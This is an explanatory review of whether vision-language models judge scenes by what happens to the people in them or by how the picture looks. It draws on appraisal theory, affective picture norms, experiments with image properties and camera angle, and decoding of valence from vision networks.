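# Do multimodal models judge scenes by what happens to people or by how the picture looks?

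## What makes an event good or bad for someone, and why pictures confuse the question

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph, it can name the objects, say how pleasant or distressing the scene is, and say whether somebody is in trouble or doing wrong. Psychologists use "valence" to mean how good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, something is. For decades they have measured it by having volunteers rate standard sets of pictures, and they publish the average scores, called norm ratings. VLMs' answers often agree with people's.

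That agreement has two possible sources. A model may have inferred the stakes, meaning what the people or animals in the scene stand to gain or lose. Or it may have responded to surface features, which belong to the picture rather than the event: colour, brightness, composition, and vantage point (the camera's height, angle and distance). Stakes and surface features tend to go together in ordinary photographs. If wedding pictures are mostly bright and pictures of car crashes mostly are not, a model that had learned only about brightness would still sort most of them correctly. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the right answer in the usual data but isn't what the question is about.

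Telling these explanations apart requires an account of what makes an event good or bad for someone that doesn't depend on how the event looks. Appraisal theory, a family of theories in the psychology of emotion, provides most of that account.

### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists hold that emotions come from a person's evaluation of what an event means for them. The idea is old (Aristotle thought that people get angry because they believe someone has slighted them unfairly), but the modern version starts with the psychologist Magda Arnold and her book *Emotion and Personality* (1960). According to *Arnold's theory of emotion in historical perspective* (Reisenzein, 2006), Arnold began from the observation that emotions have objects, since we are afraid of something or angry at someone. To have the emotion, we must know about the object and also judge it "desirable or undesirable, valuable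 or harmful for me". In Reisenzein's example, someone who is happy that Schmidt won the election believes that Schmidt won and judges the result good for themselves. Arnold added that we also judge whether the object is already here or only possible, and how hard it is to get, avoid or put up with. We feel fear when a bad event has not happened yet and looks too hard to cope with.

Richard Lazarus, who did most to spread the approach, separates knowledge from appraisal in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991). Knowledge is what a person believes about how things work and what is going on, and appraisal is the person's evaluation of what that knowledge means for their own wellbeing. Knowledge without a personal stake carries relatively little emotion. For example, two people may both know that they failed for lack of effort, yet feel differently about it. In Japan, lack of effort seems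 to be a more serious charge than lack of ability, while Americans often use it as an excuse to save face.

The distinction between knowledge and appraisal matters for pictures because a caption is knowledge. A model can write "A man is falling off a ladder" without evaluating what the fall means for the man. The distinction is also hard to apply to pictures, because Lazarus defined appraisal as a person's evaluation of what an event means for their own well-being, and someone looking at a photograph usually has no stake in the event. The viewer, whether a person or a model, has to appraise the event on behalf of someone else.

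*Appraisal theories of emotion*, a later review by Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, gives the standard definition of appraisal as the process that detects and assesses what the environment means for wellbeing. In this definition, wellbeing depends on whether a person's concerns are satisfied or obstructed. Concerns are whatever the person cares about, including needs, attachments, values, beliefs and current goals. An event therefore has valence only in relation to someone. When a penalty kick goes in, it is good for the striker and bad for the goalkeeper, so a question about "the valence of the picture" has no answer until someone specifies for whom.

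### The variables, and what a still photograph can show

Theorists break appraisal into separate variables. They disagree about the full list and about names. Ira Roseman writes of motive consistency where Klaus Scherer writes of goal conduciveness, and Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth use "perceived obstacle" for much the same ground. Moors and colleagues nonetheless find substantial agreement on a core, and five variables are enough for judging scenes:

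- **Goal relevance** is whether the event matters to something the person wants or needs.
- **Goal congruence** is whether it helps or hinders that goal.
- **Agency** is who or what caused the event, and whether they meant to.
- **Coping potential** is how far the person can change the situation or live with it. Ellsworth and Scherer, in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, divide it into control (can anyone influence this?), power (can I?) and adjustment (if not, can I adapt?).
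- **Norm compatibility** is whether what someone did fits social rules and the person's own standards. Scherer treats this as a variable of its own, while Lazarus folds it into goal congruence.

A photograph might show a girl of about eight sitting on a path beside a fallen bicycle. Her knee is bleeding and she is grimacing. A boy stands over her with one arm stretched out.

| Variable | What the photograph shows | What needs context |
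|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | An injury, which matters to anyone | Whether she cares about something else too, such as a race she was winning |
| Goal congruence | Pain and a halted ride, both bad for her | Whether she has just ridden alone for the first time and hardly minds the knee |
| Agency | Who is near her, and where his arm is | Whether the boy pushed her, hit her by accident or came over to help |
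| Coping potential | The size of the wound, and whether an adult is in view | Whether she can walk, and whether help is coming from outside the frame |
| Norm compatibility | Almost nothing here, though a punch in mid-air would show a good deal | Everything that hangs on cause and intent |

A still image conveys the first two rows well and the rest badly, because cause and intention unfold over time and a photograph shows only one moment. Ellsworth and Scherer remark that it matters whether someone steps on your foot deliberately or by mistake, but a photograph of the foot would look the same in both cases.

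The details that the photograph leaves open also distinguish one bad feeling from another. In Ellsworth and Scherer's profiles, anger, fear and sadness all involve an event that obstructs a goal. Anger also involves another person as the cause and high power to respond. Fear and sadness both involve very low power, but the outcome is likely but not settled in fear and nearly certain in sadness. The girl may be angry if the boy pushed her, and frightened if he is about to do it again. Even infants seem to register some of these differences. Lazarus describes an experiment by Stenberg and Campos in which an experimenter held babies' arms still. Three-month-olds showed general distress, four-month-olds looked angrily at the hand that held them, and seven-month-olds looked at the experimenter's face.

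The variables predict what people feel moderately well. Ellsworth and Scherer report that statistical models built on them correctly classify about 40–50% of the emotions in the studies. They also report a concern that the evidence may be circular, because the same volunteers often describe both their emotion and their appraisal of the situation, and may simply be repeating what everyone knows about anger. Written scenarios with controlled appraisals reduce that problem, but people may respond to them with social stereotypes. A language model trained on human writing is at least as susceptible to this as a volunteer is.

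No one has shown how to compute goal congruence as a single number. One event can serve one goal and obstruct another, and Ellsworth and Scherer say that nobody has specified how importance, timing and expectation combine. They suggest that survival and bodily integrity stay near the top of the hierarchy of goals and almost always take priority under threat. Experimenters therefore have a practical reason to use large, physical stakes, which leave little room to argue about whether the event is bad for the person.

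### The objection from core affect and constructed emotion

Some psychologists reject the central claim that appraisals produce emotions. James Russell starts from core affect, a simple feeling that is always present and varies in pleasantness and activation. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people construct episodes of anger or fear by applying learned concepts to such feelings. On this view, when someone says "I'm angry because he did it on purpose", the blame may be part of how they categorised an unpleasant, agitated state, and need not have come first. If so, scores for pleasantness and activation would capture the basic feeling, and the finer appraisals would describe the experience without explaining it.

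The appraisal theorists' own data give the objection some support. In *Driving the emotion process*, Scherer and Fontaine analysed the appraisals that go with different emotions and found one valence factor so strong that they had to remove its influence statistically to find the other six. These included goal relevance, coping ability, norm violation, and whether the cause was oneself or another person.

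Ellsworth and Scherer reply that pleasantness and activation are not enough to distinguish fear from anger, since both emotions are unpleasant and agitated. To distinguish them, one has to know how the person interprets the situation. Moors and colleagues add that appraisal theories specify which evaluations matter and so make predictions that can be proved wrong, while rival theories bring in cognition only vaguely. Experiments support at least one of these predictions. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) reviews studies in which participants who believed another person had harmed them became less aggressive after learning of mitigating circumstances, though only some kinds of mitigating information had this effect. Appraisal theorists have also made concessions. Many now treat appraisals as components of an emotion rather than a separate stage before it, and according to Moors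 and colleagues, few hold that appraisal is a necessary cause of the other components, though Lazarus did hold that emotion cannot occur without it.

We can judge what a VLM does with a photograph without settling most of this dispute, which concerns how feelings arise in people. Under either theory, whether the boy pushed the girl is a fact about the event, and so is the injury to her knee. The objection matters when a test requires naming a depicted person's emotion and counts only one answer as correct. Scherer and Moors describe a survey in which more than 3,000 working adults imagined overhearing two friends saying unpleasant things about them. Some 43% said they would feel anger, 38% sadness, 24% contempt and 14% good humour, and many chose more than one. Most of those answers are negative, so "this is bad for the person" is a safer label than "this person is angry".

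### Where looks have a proper place

Not all appraisal theories attribute valence to goals alone, so an influence of looks isn't necessarily a mistake. Scherer's model is a series of checks, and a flowchart reproduced in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* puts intrinsic pleasantness in the first stage, with novelty and goal relevance, and goal conduciveness in the second. Nico Frijda also includes pleasantness as a variable, as do Smith and Ellsworth, but Roseman's 1984 theory and Lazarus's theory leave it out.

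Intrinsic pleasantness depends mostly on the stimulus. Ellsworth and Scherer describe it as independent of what the organism wants at that moment. Sweet tastes, for example, are pleasant and bitter ones are not. Some of the influences they list are close to surface features. Daniel Berlyne, for instance, proposed that pleasure rises with the intensity of a stimulus up to a point and then falls, and later work added complexity and familiarity. Certain facial expressions also seem to belong in the category, so it is wider than colour and light.

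Pleasantness and goal congruence can conflict. Favourite music is still pleasant when it disrupts your concentration, and heroin users rarely deny that the injections feel good, even when the drug harms their lives. Yet Scherer and Moors found only a few studies that had tried to separate the two kinds of valence. In one attempt, *Appraisal-driven somatovisceral response patterning* (Aue and Scherer, 2008), participants looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures while bending or extending an arm, which made the picture grow or shrink. Enlarging a pleasant picture or shrinking an unpleasant one serves the viewer's goals, and the reverse works against them, so the same picture could be used in both conditions. The experiment varied what was good for the viewer, but the same logic can be applied to what is good for the person in the picture.

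### Four questions that sound alike

"How positive or negative is this image?" could be a request for any of four things.

A question about a picture may ask what a viewer would feel. The picture's looks are then legitimate evidence, because a gloomy photograph can lower a viewer's mood. The feeling also depends on the viewer. Reisenzein describes the analysis of Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher writing in the 1890s, who held that pity and Schadenfreude rest on the same belief, that another person is suffering, and differ in whether one wants that person to suffer. Appraisal theory has some difficulty explaining feelings on behalf of others. Ellsworth and Scherer doubt that pity requires a goal of one's own, and they warn that inventing a "need to feel with others" to explain it comes close to tautology.

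Whether a scene is good or bad may be a question about how things are going for the person in the picture. This is a question of goal congruence, or whether events fit that person's goals, and the lighting is irrelevant unless it is evidence about the event.

A third reading is about whether an act is wrong, which depends on agency and norms. An earthquake can be terrible for everyone in the picture even though no one did anything wrong.

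A researcher may instead let the model choose which of two images it prefers. Human ratings do not determine the right answer in that case, and a preference for sunsets would not be an error.

A surgeon cutting into a child's chest under hard white light is unpleasant to look at, probably good for the child, and not wrong. A smiling man in a sunny kitchen guides an old woman's hand as she signs away her house: the picture is pleasant, the event is bad for her, and the act is wrong if he has deceived her. (The last two judgements need a caption. The first does not, which is part of the trouble.)

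In *Levels of Valence*, Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) draw a related distinction among five kinds of valence: pleasantness, goal conduciveness, power, fit with one's self-image, and moral goodness. A picture can score differently on each, or be both good and bad on one. An image of charity work, for example, shows both the injustice of poverty and the goodness of helping. Above these five they place an overall valence, a common currency for choices such as whether to read Facebook at work (pleasant, but bad for one's goals) or proofread an article (the opposite). Pleasantness corresponds mainly to the viewer's feeling, goal conduciveness to the depicted person's situation, and moral goodness to wrongness. A forced choice between two images comes closest to measuring overall valence. Researchers who report one valence score have usually chosen among these, intentionally or not.

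### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs. In 50 of them someone comes to harm, and in the other 50 someone gets help. Human raters follow the stakes exactly, marking every harm as bad and every rescue as good. Suppose also that 45 of the 50 harm pictures are dark and 45 of the 50 help pictures are bright. The correlation between stakes and brightness, on the usual scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, is then

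(45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / (50 × 50) = 2000 / 2500 = 0.8.

Suppose a model uses no information about what is happening in a picture and answers "bad" whenever the picture is dark. It agrees with people on 90 photographs out of 100, and its answers correlate 0.8 with theirs. The same reasoning applies with more than two categories. If the human ratings equal the stakes and the model's ratings equal the surface feature, then the correlation between the model's ratings and people's equals the correlation between the feature and the stakes.

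If we rebuild the set so that 25 of the harm pictures are dark and 25 are bright, and do the same for the help pictures, the same model now agrees with people on 50 of the 100 photographs, which is chance, and its correlation with them is zero. A set in which stakes and surface features vary independently is called a crossed design.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between, so it helps to work out a few cases on a continuous scale, again with human ratings that equal the stakes:

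| What the model's rating consists of | Correlation with people, ordinary set (stakes and look correlate 0.8) | Correlation with people, crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| The look alone | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The stakes, with random error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stakes and look in equal parts | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The random error in the second row has a standard deviation three-quarters that of the stakes, which lowers the score to 0.80. In the ordinary set, that model is indistinguishable from the one that uses only the look. The model in the third row takes half its answer from the look and scores 0.95, well above the model that ignores the look but is imprecise. Leaderboards can therefore mislead, because a model can correlate better with people while relying more on a shortcut.

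The zero in the top row depends on raters ignoring the look. Real raters may not, since intrinsic pleasantness affects people too and simple image statistics predict some of their ratings. If raters gave stakes and look equal weight, a model that used the look alone would correlate 0.95 with their ratings in the ordinary set and 0.71 in the crossed set. It would be right about what viewers feel, so the crossed set needs a question about the depicted person or the act, and human answers to that same question.

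A judgement therefore follows the stakes if it changes when only the stakes change and stays the same when only the look changes. Both conditions are needed. The first rules out a model that calls every picture "neutral", even when someone is injured. The second rules out a model that reacts to any edit, responding as much to a warmer tint as to an injury. The change must also go in the right direction, towards "worse" when someone gets hurt.

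In the photograph of the girl and the bicycle, an experimenter could replace the bleeding knee with a clean one and the grimace with a grin, without changing the light or framing. A judgement of how things are going for her should become more favourable. If the experimenter then restored the injury and grimace and made the afternoon sunnier, the judgement should be the same as for the original photograph. Some edits can change both the look of a picture and the stakes for the person in it. Darkening a picture of a cyclist on a main road adds danger, while darkening a picture of a birthday cake changes only how it looks. Scherer and Moors note that when researchers use pictures to manipulate appraisals, they control the features of the event directly but can only expect that people will evaluate it in a particular way. Experimenters should therefore check with human raters whether an edit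 left the stakes unchanged before testing any model on the pictures.

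## Human ratings of emotional pictures and what image statistics predict

Researchers usually evaluate a VLM's reading of a scene by comparing it with norm ratings. Those ratings are particular people's answers to a particular question, and the look of the pictures may have influenced their answers.

### How researchers make and rate the picture sets

The best-known collection is the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), from the University of Florida. Its 1,182 colour photographs range from babies, landscapes and erotica to press pictures of war, severe injuries and corpses. Groups of about 100 volunteers rated them for valence, arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (how much in control the viewer feels), using nine-point scales made of cartoon figures. The valence ratings describe the viewer's feelings, because raters were asked how each picture made them feel, according to Damiano,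 Walther and Cunningham (2021) in *Contour features predict valence and threat judgements in scenes*. The "unhappy" end of the scale also covered feeling annoyed, melancholic or bored, so a rater bored by a picture of a mug and a rater upset by a picture of a burn victim would both give ratings towards that end.

Researchers later built other sets to extend IAPS or fill gaps in it. Redies, Grebenkina and colleagues (2020), in *Global Image Properties Predict Ratings of Affective Pictures*, describe four of them alongside it:

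| Set | Pictures | Contents | Valence scale | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 1,182 | People, animals, objects, scenes | 1–9 | Arousal, dominance |
| Geneva Affective Picture Database (GAPED) | 730 | Snakes, spiders, mistreated animals, human rights violations, some neutral and positive pictures | 1–100 | Arousal; moral and legal acceptability for some pictures |
| Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) | 1,356 | People, faces, animals, objects, landscapes | 1–9 | Arousal, approach or avoidance |
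| Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS) | 900 | People, animals, objects, scenes | 1–7 | Arousal |
| Disgust-Related Images (DIRTI) | 300 | Food, body products, dead animals, injuries, poor hygiene | 1–9 | Arousal, fear, disgust |

Of the five, only GAPED has ratings of whether a scene is acceptable. Among its 105 pictures of human rights violations, valence correlates 0.88 with moral acceptability and 0.84 with legal acceptability. A model that reproduced people's valence ratings exactly would therefore correlate 0.88 with their moral ratings of these pictures, even if it made no moral judgements.

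The norms also depend on who gave the ratings. IAPS raters were mostly white American college students. *Validation of the open biological negative image set for a Portuguese population* (Gomes, Benrós and Semin, 2023) compared 101 Portuguese volunteers' ratings of 200 pictures of animals, fruit and mushrooms with earlier ratings by Japanese volunteers. The Portuguese raters, unlike the Japanese raters, reported more arousal for the more positive pictures.

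### How far thirteen image properties predict the ratings

Redies and colleagues measured thirteen properties of every picture in the five sets. Nobody has to recognise what a picture shows in order to compute them:

- average hue, saturation and brightness (three properties);
- left-right and top-bottom symmetry;
- edge density, a measure of visual complexity;
- self-similarity, or how closely the edges in parts of the picture resemble those in the whole;
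- Fourier slope, the balance between coarse structure and fine detail, and Fourier sigma, how far the picture departs from the regular fall-off in detail found in most natural scenes;
- two entropies of edge direction, one high when edges run equally in all directions, the other high when the direction of one edge tells you little about the direction of the rest;
- two variances in the responses of an image-recognition network's early layers, which reflect how many simple features respond across the picture and how much the responses differ from one part to another.

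They then tried to predict the ratings in two ways. A classifier had to tell the third of pictures with the highest ratings from the third with the lowest, after training on 90% of them and with the other 10% as the test. Guessing would give 50%. A linear regression used all the pictures and estimated how much of the variation in ratings the properties account for. The correlations in this table are the square roots of those shares:

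| Set | Classifier accuracy, valence | Variance explained, valence | Equivalent correlation | Variance explained, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 58.2% | 6.0% | 0.24 | 8.7% |
| OASIS | 58.7% | 9.4% | 0.31 | 15.4% |
| NAPS, fear-related pictures | 59.5% | 10.2% | 0.32 | 7.6% |
| NAPS, main set | 64.3% | 14.1% | 0.38 | 13.2% |
| DIRTI | 75.5% | 16.6% | 0.41 | 19.5% |
| GAPED | 65.1% | 19.0% | 0.44 | 18.5% |

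Classifier accuracy for arousal ranged from 57.4% to 71.5%. All the accuracies were significantly better than chance, but most were modest, and the classifier was not given pictures with middling ratings. Surface features predict how people feel about these photographs, but much less well than in the previous section's invented example, where look and stakes correlated at 0.8.

Few of the individual properties relate to ratings the same way in every set. More saturated pictures are consistently rated more pleasant, by 0.13 to 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation of saturation, other properties being equal. Brighter pictures are rated more pleasant in IAPS, GAPED and OASIS but less pleasant in DIRTI, perhaps because good lighting doesn't make a picture of vomit more pleasant. A model that learned from one of the first three sets to rate brighter pictures higher would therefore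 make worse predictions on DIRTI.

Redies and colleagues stress that their study is descriptive. They suggest that photographers may match form to content, composing a pleasant landscape more carefully than a dirty sink. If so, the image properties would predict the ratings even if raters ignored them.

### Changing the look of a picture

An experimenter has to change a property to find out whether raters use it. Redies and colleagues describe an experiment that did this with the amplitude spectrum, which measures how much of a picture's contrast lies in coarse patterns and how much in fine ones. A classifier given only the spectra could separate aversive pictures from neutral ones with 70% accuracy. But when the experimenters swapped the spectra between the two groups of pictures, people's ratings did not change, so people weren't using the spectrum.

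The evidence that looks predict ratings is stronger for contours. Damiano and colleagues measured the length, angularity and orientation of the lines in artists' tracings of all 1,182 IAPS photographs. Long lines went with pleasant ratings, and sharply angled or vertical lines with unpleasant ones. The relationship was weak, with lines explaining 4% of the variance in valence, or about 2% after correcting for the 22 predictors in the regression. In the 707 pictures with a visible background they explained 8% (about 5% corrected), and in the 456 close-ups the regression was not significant. The three pictures with the fewest long lines were all of snakes, because the artists had traced the scales.

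The same researchers then tested lines without the scenes. They took lines from drawings of ordinary beaches, forests, offices and streets, sorted them by length, angularity and orientation, and scattered them into abstract pictures. Online participants saw four pictures at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, or the safest and the most threatening. They tended to pick long, smooth, horizontal lines as positive and safe, and short, jagged lines that weren't horizontal as negative and threatening. So lines can influence these judgements when a picture contains nothing else. A forced choice among abstract drawings cannot show how much lines matter when a photograph also contains a man with a knife. Some participants also said their "safe" pictures looked like landscapes, so they may have been judging a scene they thought they saw.

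Lu, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of contrast and color on subjective rating of fearfulness*, altered the contrast and colour of real photographs. They collected 157 pictures without human faces, including animals, weapons, steep drops, city streets and burning buildings. They sorted these into five levels of fearfulness using ratings from a separate group of 43 students. In one experiment, 56 students rated high-contrast and low-contrast versions from 1 (not scary at all) to 7. In the other, 53 students rated colour and greyscale versions. Participants saw the two versions in separate blocks, so the cleanest comparison uses only the first block, before memory of the other version could affect their ratings.

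In that block, the picture's fear level accounted for 47% of the variance in the contrast experiment, and contrast for a non-significant 2%. In the colour experiment, fear level accounted for 45% and colour for a significant 7% (p = 0.03). Lu and colleagues also measured sensitivity (how well someone's ratings distinguish frightening pictures from the rest) separately from the criterion (how readily they give high ratings). Higher contrast improved sensitivity slightly, though the reported p-value of 0.03 is for a one-sided test. Colour did not affect sensitivity but raised ratings for both harmless and frightening pictures.

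Brightness seems to have some effect too. Lu and colleagues and Gomes and colleagues both cite Lakens and colleagues' finding that people tend to evaluate brighter images more positively.

### When viewers cannot tell what a picture shows

In *Subjective Affective Responses to Natural Scenes Require Understanding, Not Spatial Frequency Bands*, Mastria, Codispoti and colleagues (2024) tested whether people respond to an unpleasant picture even when they can't work out what is in it, as they should if looks alone were enough to produce a feeling. The study used 15 viewers and 90 photographs of people, all with the same brightness and contrast. Thirty were pleasant (erotic couples and babies), 30 neutral (daily activities) and 30 unpleasant (attacks and injuries).

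The researchers filtered each picture to keep one of five bands of spatial frequency, from 4 cycles per image, which leaves only coarse blobs, to 512, which leaves only the finest detail. Each viewer saw each picture once, in one band, for 800 milliseconds. The viewer rated valence and arousal on nine-point scales and then typed a short description of the scene. Two coders who did not know the filtering condition counted a description as correct if it fell in the right category.

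When viewers described the scene correctly, its content strongly affected their valence ratings (F(2,28) = 108.38, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.89), and the band had no overall effect on valence (F(4,56) = 0.42, p = 0.79). Partial η² is the share of variance that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Viewers made few mistakes in the middle bands, so the researchers compared correct and incorrect descriptions only in the coarsest and finest:

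| Rating | Effect of content, scene described correctly | Effect of content, scene described incorrectly | Interaction of content and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | F = 23.15, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.62 | F = 1.16, p = 0.33, partial η² = 0.08 | F = 13.47, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.49 |
| Arousal | F = 13.19, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.49 | F = 2.15, p = 0.135, partial η² = 0.13 | F = 12.27, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.47 |

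People who mistook an injury in a filtered picture for something harmless did not, on average, feel worse after seeing it. The visual features that remained after filtering had no detectable effect on how people felt when they didn't recognize the injury.

The experiment had only 15 viewers, and in the conditions that matter most they rarely described unpleasant pictures correctly, succeeding on 12 of 90 presentations in the coarsest band and 6 of 90 in the finest. At least nine viewers therefore had no correct unpleasant trial in the finest band, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. (An analysis without the estimates gave the same pattern with less power.) In the finest band, even correctly described unpleasant scenes did not get significantly lower valence ratings than neutral ones. Arousal ratings also depended partly on the filtering and were weaker in the coarsest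 and finest bands. With 15 viewers, a non-significant result is compatible with a small effect of how the picture looks, but hard to reconcile with a large one.

### Camera height, angle and distance

Film textbooks say that filming someone from below makes them seem powerful and filming them from above makes them seem weak. In *The power of pictures*, Giessner and colleagues (2011) found in four archival studies that media pictures tend to show powerful people from below. Camera angle in such pictures is therefore associated with status, and a model trained on them could learn this association without understanding anything about power.

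Camera angle and distance have little to do with the valence ratings in IAPS. In *Danger, Sex, and Everything Else*, Cores-Sarría and colleagues coded both in 722 IAPS pictures of people and compared them with the norms. In follow-up tests, the only effect on valence was that closer erotic pictures were rated more pleasant. Framing mattered more for arousal and dominance. Threatening pictures taken from low angles were rated more arousing than those taken from high angles (p = 0.015), and viewers felt less in control (p = 0.005). These comparisons are between different photographs, so whatever led photographers to choose a low angle could also explain the difference.

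Experiments that film or photograph the same person from different heights avoid that problem, but their results do not agree well. Baranowski and Hecht (2017), in *Effect of Camera Angle on Perception of Trust and Attractiveness*, showed 34 students short clips of 12 actors promising to share money. Trust averaged 5.03 out of 9 at eye level, 4.57 from 30 degrees above and 4.27 from 30 degrees below (partial η² = 0.23). Only the difference between eye level and the low angle was clearly significant. Each angle was a separate take, so the performances may have differed slightly. Angle had no effect on attractiveness, whereas *Taking the Perfect Selfie* reports that raising and turning the camera increased facial attractiveness by more than one standard deviation.

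The best-controlled comparison for threat is in *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025), which used photographs of a man taken simultaneously from below and at eye level for a climate poster. In the first experiment, 240 Swiss adults rated how far the poster tried to pressure or manipulate them, a measure of threat to their freedom of choice rather than of physical danger. The low angle raised the average from 2.36 to 2.61 on a five-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Replacing a happy face with an angry one raised it by 0.55.

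Camera position also affects how people judge intent and blame, at least in video. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) showed people police incidents filmed by either a body camera or a dashboard camera. In the first experiment, with 250 participants, body camera footage led to lower ratings of the officer's intent (d = 0.43, where d is the difference in standard deviations), blame (d = 0.63) and deserved punishment (d = 0.76) than dashboard footage. Across all eight experiments, the effect on intent averaged a correlation of 0.30.

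Part of this is a difference in evidence. In a later experiment, people watched someone tip over a cup or kick over a bin. On average, they rated intent at 6.40 out of 7 from the dashboard view, 4.97 from a body camera that hid the wearer's limbs, and 6.46 from a body camera that showed the wearer's arms or feet. A viewer who can't see the leg that kicks the bin has less evidence of intent, so a lower rating may be reasonable.

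That excuse is harder to make for recorded confessions. *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2002) describes an earlier experiment in which 75% of viewers judged a confession voluntary when the camera faced the suspect, and 42% when it showed suspect and detective equally. In the paper's own mock trial, which took participants four to five hours, camera position also affected verdicts. A judge's warning not to be influenced by the camera did not remove the effect. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009) later found the same bias with real police recordings.

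The evidence for still photographs is thin. Baranowski and Hecht describe the earlier experiments on camera angle as few and inconsistent, and many use a handful of faces or newsreaders. Participants mostly judged the character or power of the person shown. The closest they came to judging how an event was going for that person was judging whether a suspect was coerced.

### A baseline for models

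In the regressions, thirteen measurements that involve no recognition of objects or events correlate 0.24 to 0.44 with human valence ratings, depending on the picture set. This gives a rough floor for judging VLMs, since a model that agrees with the human ratings much more closely is using something else as well. It could still be using a shortcut, because the thirteen measurements leave out vantage point and setting. A setting such as a hospital ward or a beach may predict the rating regardless of what is happening there. IAPS is the hardest set to predict from these measurements, so a high score on it is somewhat more informative than the same score on GAPED.

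People's ratings also depend on how a picture looks, so a model isn't necessarily mistaken when its ratings do too. Lu and colleagues' students, for example, rated photographs as slightly less frightening without colour. It may be more useful to compare how strongly people's and models' ratings depend on colour relative to the fear level of the picture. For the students, fear level explained about six times as much of the ratings as colour did. That ratio depends on the pictures and on how drastic the edit is, so it would have to be measured on the same pictures for people and models. A model with a much lower ratio would be relying on colour more than people do.

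## Reading valence from the internal features of vision networks

Thirteen simple measurements of how a picture looks account for 9.4% of the variance in people's valence ratings of the OASIS photographs. The internal features of an ordinary image-recognition network, which was not trained on feelings, account for about 44%. The second figure comes from linear decoding, which can show that a network holds enough information to reconstruct the ratings but is poor at showing whether that information concerns the event, the setting or the picture's appearance.

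### How linear decoding works

A vision network turns a picture into numbers through a series of layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures, parts and whole objects. The numbers in a layer are its features for that picture. To decode valence, researchers freeze the network so that it can't learn anything further, run all the pictures through it, and fit one weight per feature so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the average human rating:

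predicted rating = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + constant

They then apply the weights to pictures they left out of the fitting and correlate the predictions with the real ratings.

The left-out pictures are essential, because features often outnumber pictures. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, had 900 photographs and, even after compressing the larger layers, 5,830 features for each one. With that many weights, some combination will reproduce any 900 ratings perfectly, including random ones. They therefore used ridge regression, which minimises

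(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

and so discourages large weights. They fitted the weights on 899 pictures, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture.

No prediction can match the ratings perfectly, since a different group of raters would have given slightly different averages. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, Conwell and colleagues split the raters into random halves many times and correlated the two sets of averages, with a correction for the smaller groups. Dividing a network's squared correlation with the ratings by the squared ceiling gives the share of explainable variance it predicts. The average network's valence predictions correlated 0.663 with the ratings and the ceiling was 0.992, so the share is 0.663² / 0.992² = 0.45.

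### What 180 networks contain

Conwell and colleagues did this for every layer of 180 networks and kept each network's best layer. Their main analysis covers 72 networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories using ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million pictures. They used both OASIS and a second image set, which contains art, faces, buildings and landscapes and has only beauty ratings.

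| Ratings | Average correlation with human ratings | Noise ceiling | Explainable variance explained | Individual raters who matched the group average less well than the network did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, valence | 0.663 | 0.992 | 45% | 17% |
| OASIS, arousal | 0.688 | 0.963 | 51% | 78% |
| OASIS, beauty | 0.746 | 0.989 | 57% | 74% |
| Second set, beauty | 0.671 | 0.862 | 61% | 100% |

The networks did worst on valence. The average network matched the group's ratings of arousal and beauty better than most individual people did, but 83% of people matched the group's valence ratings at least as well as the network.

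Colours and edges can't account for most of this accuracy. Conwell and colleagues also tested copies of the 72 networks with random weights, and every copy did worse than the trained version. The best layer for valence was on average 95% of the way through the network, and across all the ratings the correlation rose by 0.42 from the first layer to the last. They also compared 24 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same indoor photographs but for different tasks, such as finding edges, estimating depth or classifying objects. For each of the four sets of ratings, the two best networks were those trained to recognise objects and scenes.

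### What "perceptual" means here

Conwell and colleagues argue from these results that perception may contribute far more to feelings than many psychological theories suggest. They call 160 of the networks purely perceptual because these have no body, no deliberate reasoning and no training on language or emotion. The label describes how the networks' features came about, so it doesn't imply that those features represent only the surface properties of a picture.

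ImageNet's categories include assault rifles, ambulances, tarantulas and golden retrievers. A network that can tell them apart has features that differ between a rifle and a retriever, and a readout's fitted weights can lower a picture's score for one and raise it for the other. Objects are often good evidence of what is at stake for the people in a scene, but they don't determine it. A readout that relied on objects alone would give similar scores to a rifle in a museum case and a rifle pointed at a child.

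Conwell and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They tested 22 networks trained on ImageNet pictures without category labels, and these did just as well (an average correlation of 0.688 across all ratings, against 0.685 with labels), so labels aren't necessary. As they acknowledge, though, a network can form categories without being given names for them, and the features that predict feelings may also predict what the object is.

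The differences between kinds of picture fit the idea that objects and settings do much of the work. Averaged over valence, arousal and beauty, the networks' predictions correlated 0.756 with people's ratings for OASIS landscapes and only 0.608 for pictures of people. Raters agreed about valence to a similar degree in both categories, so noisy ratings don't explain the gap there. What happens to someone matters more in pictures of people than in landscapes, and it may be the part that these features capture least well. (People also differ in expression, age and much else, so this is only a hint.)

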